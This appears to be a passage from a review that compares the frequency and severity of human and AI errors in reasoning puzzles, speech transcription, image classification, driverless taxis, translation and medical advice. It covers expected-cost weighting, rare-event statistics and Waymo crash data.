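GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, close to the human rate of 71.5%. But the model's figure reflects how its own answer varied across runs, while the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly. Each person was asked only once, so their consistency is unknown.

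Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated why language models recommend walking to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. In every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but it did not rule out walking. Six of the models recommended walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

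The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance. It had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small influence was enough to change its answer. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and asked for a reason, the same model was right in only one of ten runs.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute such failures to *salience bias*, in which a prominent detail distracts a model from an unstated requirement. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it recognised the problem and declined the plan only 54.8% of the time. Eight of the others did so less than 30% of the time.

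Those rates don't measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because the team kept requests that a strong model had failed. There are no human results, so the gap between people and models on these requests is unknown. The failures don't seem to come from missing knowledge. GLM-5.1, for example, noticed the problem but still helped with the plan in 44.0% of its responses. When Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the distracting story, each model got more than 90% right.

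### Changing one word

A model can answer the car wash question correctly just because it always chooses driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right answer. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version. The table shows how often people and models chose the more cautious action, such as driving, when the scenario required it and when it did not.

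| | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The two DeepSeek models had nearly the same accuracy as people in both columns. The others were too cautious more often, but when people made errors, they also tended to be too cautious. So on this test, most of the models differed from people more in how often they made errors than in the direction of those errors.

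The human figures overstate how well people do, because the team kept only scenarios on which at least four of the five people agreed. This also leaves very few human errors to compare with the models', so the data can't show whether people and models find the same scenarios confusing.

Changes to the surrounding instructions can matter more than changes to the question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. The model was never right without instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when it had to describe the situation and the task before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method worked in all 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but accuracy fell to between 0% and 30% when the instructions were part of a longer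 prompt.

Neither experiment tested people, whose answers also depend on wording. McShane's question about survival is better evidence that models and people differ, because the same change of wording affected models much more than it affected researchers.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech recognition offers a comparison at almost equal accuracy. The usual measure is *word error rate*: the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, compared Microsoft's best system with professional transcribers on two sets of recorded calls:

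| Calls | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers discussing a set topic) | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| CallHome (friends and family) | 11.0% | 11.3% |

The machine and the human transcribers had trouble with many of the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates for each speaker was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Their most common errors also involved the same short words, such as "a", "and" and "it". Conference visitors who tried to tell the human transcript of a sentence from the machine's were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

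The one clear exception was "uh", which the machine transcribed as a word like "uh-huh" 74 times, compared with nine times for people. The sounds are similar, but "uh" usually means that the speaker wants to continue, while "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue. Stolcke and Droppo think that people rarely confuse the two because they keep track of who wants to talk. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), an earlier paper on the project, suggests the simpler explanation that the machine's training data contained hasty transcripts. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

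Lists of common errors make human and machine transcribers look more alike than they are, because short words are so frequent that almost any transcriber will make many errors on them. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, allowed for this by dividing errors by how often each kind of word occurred in the same calls. People more often left words out, while the machine more often replaced them with other words. In the family calls, the machine left out 49% fewer words than people but was 80% more likely to mishear a content word, such as a noun or verb.

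People were especially likely to omit words such as "uh" and "uh-huh", though they seldom confused them. People may understand these signals without noticing the words, or may skip the words to save time. The visitors at the conference might have done better if they had known that people drop words, while the machine replaces them with others.

*Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were judgment calls, for example about contractions or unclear speech. Some errors that people and machines share may therefore be reasonable alternatives to the reference transcript.

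### Noise, accents and invented passages

The Switchboard and CallHome recordings contain little noise, and their speakers don't represent the current US population, so equal error rates for people and machines on these calls don't guarantee equal rates elsewhere. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which several commercial-grade systems had error rates that were on average more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. They also cite a study that found more errors when people read scripts with emotion. Both studies compared groups of recordings, so they can't show whether human transcribers would have the same difficulty.

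Even the 2017 system did very badly when people shared a telephone, because it was designed for one speaker at each end of the line. Its error rates for two such people were 37.5% and 64.7%. Without those two, the correlation between human and machine error rates on CallHome rises from 0.73 to 0.80.

Word error rate also does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones. In the family calls, the Microsoft system was about three times as likely as people to add a content word that was not in the reference transcript. Many of these additions came from mishearing, as when it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise". Some newer systems generate text much as a language model does and can invent whole sentences. To compare this behavior with people's, researchers would need to give human transcribers the same recordings, including the silent and unclear parts, and count invented passages separately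 from misheard words.

### When are the errors alike?

People and models seem to make more similar errors when they have the same information. Models chose the wrong answers students most often choose more frequently when they could compare all the options, as students do. In Stolcke and Droppo's study, the transcribers heard short segments of each call, and neither they nor the machine could use the rest of the conversation. IBM's transcribers had access to whole CallHome conversations and had an error rate of only 6.8%. They also listened many more times, so context may not explain the whole improvement. But the two results suggest that people matched the machine partly because they lacked information they would normally use. Blurring pictures made a vision model's errors more human-like for a similar reason.

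What people write down probably also affects which mistakes models make. Scientific papers often treat a p-value of 0.05 as a boundary between an effect and no effect, so a model can learn that habit from them. People have much less reason to write that a car must be at the car wash, but they often advise walking short distances. This would explain why many models fail on the car wash question more often than people, but nobody has tested it by changing the text a model is trained on.

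Such an experiment could also show whether models copy human errors at all. Lampinen and colleagues point out that believable statements are usually true, so a model might learn to favor them because this helps it predict text. People might have learned the same habit from experience. Removing all bad arguments from the training text should reduce the error if models copy it, but they would probably keep making it if they learn it because believable statements are usually true.

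## Weighting errors by severity

Accuracy and word error rate give every error the same weight, however serious it is. A researcher who wants to compare the harm done by a person's errors and a model's has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

### Expected cost

The usual method is to sort the errors into types, give each type a severity weight, and calculate

expected cost = sum over error types of (error rate × severity weight).

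The result is the average harm per item, measured in errors of weight 1. Suppose a person and a model each make 50 errors on 1,000 items, and a minor error has weight 1, a major one 5 and a critical one w:

| | Minor | Major | Critical | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Model | 45 | 2 | 3 | 55 + 3w |

Dividing each total by 1,000 gives the expected severity-weighted error per item. The two totals are equal when 3w = 35, so the model is worse when a critical error weighs more than about 11.7 minor ones. The model's total is 85 at w = 10 and 115 at w = 20.

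The break-even point for w also depends on the weight of a major error, rising from 11.7 to 19.7 when that weight is raised from 5 to 8. But if a critical error counts three times as much as a major one, the model is worse whatever weight a major error has.

For classification, the weights go into a *cost matrix*, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each possible decision. Each cell holds the cost of making that decision when that category is the true one. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes the expected cost as

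sum over all cells of (cost × share of items in the true category × share of those items that get this decision).

If every error has a weight of 1 and every right answer has a weight of 0, the average weight is the ordinary error rate. Accuracy is therefore also a weighted measure, and it treats all errors as equally bad.

The formula separates how common each category is from how well a system handles it, which is useful because test sets often contain a higher proportion of disease cases than the population does. Suppose a radiologist and a model each make 50 errors on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer. The radiologist misses 5 cancers and raises 45 false alarms, while the model misses 15 and raises 35. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the radiologist's weighted total is 145 and the model's is 335. If both keep the same rates of misses and false alarms in a population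 where only 2 scans in 1,000 show cancer, the radiologist's total falls to about 51 and the model's to about 49, so the model is slightly better.

Ferrer also recommends comparing results with the best system that makes the same decision for every item. In this population, that system never reports cancer, and its weighted errors total only 40. With these weights, neither the radiologist nor the model is worth using, although both are right on more than 95% of the scans.

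Weights should influence decisions as well as scores. Someone who thinks that missing a disease is X times as bad as treating a healthy person should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + X), or about 5% when X is 20. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families adjust in this way. The models were told how many times worse one kind of error was than the other, then read 768 patient records and rated each patient's risk of diabetes as high or low. As the stated severity of each kind of error increased, the answers shifted consistently in the right direction in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, and the experiment did not include people.

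### Where the weights come from

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks, with costs that fit the task as closely as possible. Those costs are difficult to find.

The easiest way to rate the severity of errors is to use a hierarchy of categories. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) use WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns behind ImageNet, and measure severity by how far up one must go to find a category that contains both the right answer and the wrong one. Mistaking a husky for a malamute is mild because both belong to a narrow category of dogs, while mistaking a husky for a snowplow is severe because they share only a category near the top. Networks made far fewer mistakes over the years up to 2019, but by this measure the mistakes they still made were about as severe as before.

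However, the similarity between two categories is a poor guide to the harm caused by confusing them. Bertinetto and colleagues themselves point out that a self-driving car that mistakes a person for a tree is more dangerous than one that mistakes a lamppost for a tree. A hierarchy that groups living things together would rank the first mistake as less severe, because a person and a tree are both alive.

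Expert harm scales measure harm more directly. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in 100 medical cases. On their nine-point scale, 1 means that taking the action could do severe harm, 9 means that leaving it out could, and the middle means that it makes little difference either way. The team gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With those weights, the person in the first example has a total of 120 and the model 133, so the model is worse. The team chose the weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of AI systems. That makes sense for a ranking, but it doesn't show that patients would consider a severe error 24 times as bad as a mild one.

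Researchers can also ask the people harmed by errors how severe each kind is. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered 72 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between two scans for bowel cancer. One scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms for that one cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most that the experiment offered, and 38% of patients would not set any limit.

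Either figure would change the result in the example with 2 cancers in 1,000 scans. If a missed cancer is as bad as 1,250 false alarms, never reporting cancer does as much harm as 2,500 false alarms, compared with about 300 for the radiologist and 790 for the model. Both are then well worth using, and the radiologist is far better than the model.

These answers may not reflect what people would choose after more thought. Participants learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures, so 4,250 false alarms would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. About a third of those who at first accepted any number of false alarms set a limit after Boone and colleagues reminded them of the harms.

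One way to compare very different harms is to value them in money. The same participants said how much they would pay for a scan that found more cancers without extra false alarms. The median answer was £201–500 among patients and £101–200 among professionals, although the patients had lower incomes. But people with less money can generally pay less, so this method makes harm to them look smaller. Counting actual injuries avoids this problem, but the count depends partly on luck, because a wrong dose injures nobody if a nurse notices it in time.

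Weights can also be inferred from choices between systems, an approach that *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) develops. Someone who accepts weights of 1 and 5 for minor and major errors, and still prefers the person in the first example, must consider a critical error worse than 11.7 minor ones. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

### Grading the last mistakes on ImageNet

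In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues graded every mistake that a large Vision Transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The model made 676 apparent mistakes, but a panel of five researchers judged that in 298 of them the model was right, the answer was unclear or the official label was wrong. That left 378 mistakes, on fewer than 2% of the photographs.

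The panel called a mistake major if someone who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, and minor if it was more subtle. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, while confusing two breeds of large white dog was minor. About 41% of the 378 mistakes were major. A more accurate model made 249 mistakes, of which 36% were major. The difference between those percentages could easily be due to chance. The more accurate model made fewer mistakes of both kinds, so its severity-weighted error is lower whatever weights are used.

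Both models were slightly more accurate overall than the best human labeller, but the panel did not grade the person's mistakes, so we don't know whose were worse. The published accuracies imply that roughly three quarters of the person's errors were on animals and other organisms, compared with about half of the Vision Transformer's. Many confusions between similar species are minor, so weighting errors by severity would probably favor the person.

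The review also tested the hierarchy as a measure of similarity. The panel judged that 81% of mistakes confused similar things when the categories were one step apart, compared with 54% when they were three steps apart. But the panel also considered a goblet and a vase similar, although they are four steps apart.

### When raters disagree

The ImageNet panel acknowledged that its grades were subjective, and trained professionals also disagree about harm. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found a kappa of only 0.21 when Korean nurses graded harm to patients on a standard scale. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, pairs of doctors agreed in 92.9% of cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was 0.12 because harm was so rare that they would have agreed in about 92% by chance.

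Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among their physicians, but they count three ratings as agreeing if they lie within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. The team counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe, and otherwise moves it down a level. This makes the severe ratings more credible but probably misses some severe errors. If each physician independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time.

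When there are few critical errors, regrading just one can noticeably change the break-even weight. If raters downgraded one of the model's three critical errors in the first example to major, the break-even weight would rise from 11.7 to 15.

### Reporting critical errors separately

An average can hide the most serious errors. The average severity of a system's mistakes is especially misleading because, as *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) points out, additional minor mistakes lower it. Ten mistakes of severity 10 average 10. Adding ten of severity 1 lowers the average to 5.5, even though the system has become worse. Expected cost doesn't have this flaw because it averages over all items, including those the system gets right, but many small improvements can still offset a disastrous mistake.

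Researchers can avoid this by reporting severe errors separately. Wu and colleagues give the share of cases with a severe error alongside their weighted score, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares physicians and language models separately on harmful advice and on unnecessary care. Readers can then apply their own weights, but they still have to weigh the errors against each other if they must choose one system. Someone who rejects the model in the first example because of its three critical errors accepts eight additional major errors from the person.

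### Rare errors need large samples

The person in that example made no critical errors in 1,000 items, but could still make them at a low rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero events in n trials is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this rule for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the events.

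The upper limit on the person's rate of critical errors is 3 in 1,000, the same as the rate observed for the model. If both had the same true rate, the model would still make all three critical errors one time in eight. A test of 1,000 items is too small to show that the model makes more critical errors than the person, even though the severity-weighted comparison depends on those errors.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to get a clean result on 520 prompts as one that does harm once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

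Measuring a low error rate precisely takes even more trials than ruling out a higher one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million trials. They reduce this number by concentrating on questions that a model tends to fail. On one template for arithmetic problems, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. For another model and template, concentrating on failure-prone questions cut the number of trials 156-fold.

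Researchers can estimate a model's rare errors by running it on thousands of variations of a question. People would tire or learn the answers, so estimates of their rare errors usually have to come from records of real work. Those records omit errors that nobody noticed or reported, which can make people look safer than they are.

### Should harm count more when a machine causes it?

Many people accept fewer errors from machines than from people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI tool misread its first patient's knee X-ray. On average, the 44 respondents would accept errors in 11.3% of arthritis reports by people but only 6.8% of those by AI. The tool's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, and people's was 10% to 14%, so the staff's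 limit would exclude a tool about as accurate as their colleagues. The poll was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about people first.

Women in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography in Sweden* were also more forgiving when radiologists missed cancers than when AI did. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, patients cared much more about the error rate and about having the result checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. Evidence on blame is also mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites one study in which people blamed robots more than humans for the same choice, and another in which they blamed AI and human decision-makers similarly for bail decisions.

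The best argument for equal weights is that an injury is just as bad for the patient whether a person or a model causes it. Extra weight on machine errors can also lead to more injuries. The Copenhagen limits imply that an AI error counts about 1.7 times as much as a human one. Suppose that people cause 100 serious injuries a year at some task and a model would cause 70. With a weight of 1.7, the model's 70 injuries count as 119, so a hospital would keep the people, and 30 more patients would be injured each year than with the model.

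There are still good reasons to worry more about some machine errors. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that an AI's errors could be systematic, while a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Expected cost does not reflect this difference. A hundred injuries have the same expected cost whether they are spread over a year or happen on one day, but a hundred in one day could overwhelm a hospital. People may also value having someone to hold responsible.

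Because these concerns are about how errors spread and who is responsible for them, they are better counted separately than by giving every machine error more weight. A flat increase would penalize a model's isolated slip as heavily as a fault that recurs in every hospital using the model. A hospital could instead estimate, for example, how many patients a repeated fault would harm before anyone noticed it.

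## Severity of human and AI errors in driving, translation and medicine

Driving allows the most direct comparison of the harm done by human and AI errors, because researchers can count injuries instead of asking raters what an error might have caused.

### Crashes of driverless taxis

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of all human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the same areas. The method follows a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

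| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Each crash is rated by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest for the worst injuries. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while people driving the same distance would have had about 58.

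*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion, although it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate was 63% lower than human drivers' for crashes without injury and 81% lower for crashes with nonfatal injuries.

Both studies compare Waymo with human drivers overall, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. Remote staff also help Waymo's cars in confusing situations, so the rates are for software with some human support.

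### Unreported crashes

Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report any physical contact involving a driverless car. But human drivers fail to report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries, according to a federal estimate that Waymo uses.

Waymo therefore leaves out minor contacts and divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that people report. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so if people fail to report some of those too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

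Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They considered only 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars serious enough that a person would or might have reported them. That gives 1.28 incidents per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting all 372 incidents would misleadingly put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The team's judgments are subjective, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 of the other 308 incidents for the two rates to be equal.

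Towing, a common sign of a serious crash, is also misleading for automated cars, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves even when the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all companies with automated cars, tow trucks took only the automated car after 791 crashes and only the other vehicle after 159.

### Road type and empty cars

Neither study includes freeways, which accounted for 22% of people's police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh's team examined. Human crash rates also vary by city. Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Rates differ between neighborhoods too, so Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

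Teoh and colleagues did not make this adjustment within cities. In their data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also drove a larger share of their miles on such roads, slower traffic could explain part of their lower injury rate.

Driverless cars are also often empty. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes involving 64 Waymo cars, 31 of which had nobody inside. Jang estimates the effect of this on injuries for driverless cars in general. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 44% of the crashes in which the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the 38-point gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

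Waymo's cars sometimes drive with no one on board, which can reduce injuries but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not a car is empty, and that its advantage over human drivers is about as large for airbag deployments as for injuries. This is a good argument that most of the injury advantage does not come from empty seats.

### Different kinds of crashes

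The remaining crashes also differ in type. The next table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | People | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

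Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of people's. The Waymo car is usually the one in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Hard braking by driverless cars might lead to such crashes, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

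### Why fatal crashes need more miles

In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none. They had none, which is very weak evidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. By the rule of three from the previous section, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate.

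At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report its fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But its count of three serious-injury crashes includes any fatal ones, so it had at most three fatal crashes in these data, apart from any for which it could not yet obtain a police report. Even three instead of six could easily be luck. An observed rate of half the human one would become statistically significant only after roughly 700 million miles.

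### Failures with unusual causes

Crash rates leave out dangerous behavior that happens to hurt nobody. Several such failures appear in Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

In fall 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to software meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update, the software sometimes classified a car as being in the way of the stopped bus and moved it on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

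Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figures. It would be strange for a person to make this error for the same reason, but there is no evidence here that Waymo's cars made it more often than people do.

Waymo updated all 3,067 cars within two weeks, which would be impossible with 3,067 human drivers. But in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The later incidents don't prove that the update failed, since the period after it was about six times as long as the period before. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also looking into incidents with school buses in Austin.

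NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case, in which an empty self-driving car detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software slowed the car but failed to stop it. People also drive into floods, and the report doesn't compare their errors with the software's.

Waymo's cars have also entered closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars entered closed sections five times in the Phoenix area on April 19, and that seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas seven human drivers would usually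 make it independently unless they were following each other.

The problem returned in the fall, when Waymo recalled its whole fleet for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days earlier, California had barred the cars from its freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. None of this affects Waymo's published lead, because the crash comparison covers only surface streets and the company reported no injuries from the closed lanes. These failures would count heavily if errors were weighted by the harm they could have done.

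### Rating translation errors

Translation researchers do weight errors by potential harm, since they rarely know what happened to the reader. The usual scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater, ideally a professional translator, compares a translation with the original, marks each error, and records its type and whether it is minor or major. *REBEAL* (2026) gives the standard weights:

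| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Passage that isn't a translation of the original at all | 25 |

The score is the sum of the weights, so lower is better. Ten missing articles would normally add 10 points, and ten missing "nots" would add 50. *REBEAL* also scores critical errors as major, so a reversed dosage instruction adds no more points than a major error in a hotel brochure. The scheme works well for comparing general quality but is a poor guide to medical or legal risk.

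MQM became prominent when researchers used it to overturn a claim that machines translated as well as people. Crowd workers for the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had rated some systems as highly as human translators. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to mark the errors of leading systems from the 2020 contest. The professionals ranked the systems very differently than the crowd workers had, and clearly preferred the human translations.

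Crowd workers seem to prefer translations that stay close to the original wording. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that they rank literal machine translations above freer human ones. The machine translation conference WMT now uses professional translators as raters.

Even expert raters may no longer rate human translations above machine translations. *REBEAL*, which analyzes WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024, states in its title that human references are no longer the best translation. A reference is a human translation that the organisers commission, and WMT rates it alongside the machines' output. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations had fewer accuracy errors than the human reference on part of the 2024 test.

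However, first place on that part of the test depended on the raters and the method. In WMT's own ratings, the human reference was best, with an MQM score of 0.99. When the researchers repeated the rating by the same method, Claude 3.5 came first with 7.56. When they used their own method, a system called Dubformer came first with 8.21. The new raters evidently marked many more errors than WMT's. If raters differ this much in strictness, we can't conclude much from a small gap between a person and a machine. The researchers also note that the usual methods focus on accuracy, so human translators get little credit for better style.

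WMT's organisers have been making their tests harder. *Pearmut* (2026) cites their 2025 results under the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" and their 2026 results under a subtitle that mentions "contrastive" human evaluation. The preliminary 2025 ranking is not reliable evidence about human parity, because it was based on automatic scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that these scores may favor systems that generate several translations and use a similar score to choose one. The official ranking relies on human raters.

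### Harmful advice and harmful omissions in medicine

NOHARM, the medical benchmark whose harm scale is described in the previous section, grades models and physicians on the same cases. Wu and colleagues based the 100 cases on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients.

An error can be harmful advice or a harmful omission. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue taking nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying the drug again, and the researchers present this as the weaker answer.

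The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models. Wu and colleagues also included an imaginary doctor who only reassures the patient.

| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 12–15 | about 9 |
| Weakest models | about 40 | about 22 |
| Reassurance only | 29 | about 29 |

The weakest models produced a larger number of severe errors than doing nothing would have, but they put fewer patients at risk because their errors were concentrated in fewer cases. The number of patients at risk probably matters more, since the harm a patient can suffer from one consultation is limited.

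Omissions made up 50% of all harmful errors but 77% of severe ones, so a safety test that checks only for dangerous advice would miss most of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) also reports more harm from omissions than from bad advice in all six models it covers. GPT-5.2, for instance, averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harmful advice. But *IatroBench* doesn't give comparable scores for clinicians, so it can't show whether omissions are a particular weakness of AI.

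For comparison with the models, ten internists answered 30 of the NOHARM cases, using the internet and medical references but no AI. On safety, which weights each error by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, and the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the internists on completeness, the share of cases in which every important action was recommended. Internists and models did not differ significantly on restraint, which measures how well they avoided care of doubtful value.

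The physicians' main disadvantage was therefore in what they left out, which is also where the scoring is most open to question. Eight language models produced the list of possible actions, so it may lack some good ideas that only a physician would have. The automatic grader also tends to count an action as omitted if the answer implies it without stating it. A doctor writing to a colleague may not spell out routine follow-up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may not see all the counseling as their job. The lead of 9.7 points may also be too high, because only ten physicians took part and the best of 31 models was chosen after the test.

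### When weighting changes the ranking

On surface streets, Waymo had fewer crashes than people at every level from property damage to serious injury, so human driving does more harm per mile however these levels are weighted. The ratio of human to Waymo harm is 5.6 if serious and slight injuries count equally, and about 14 if a serious injury counts 100 times as much as a slight one. The choice of which minor contacts to count matters more, because it changed Waymo's apparent crash rate from nearly double the human rate to a third of it.

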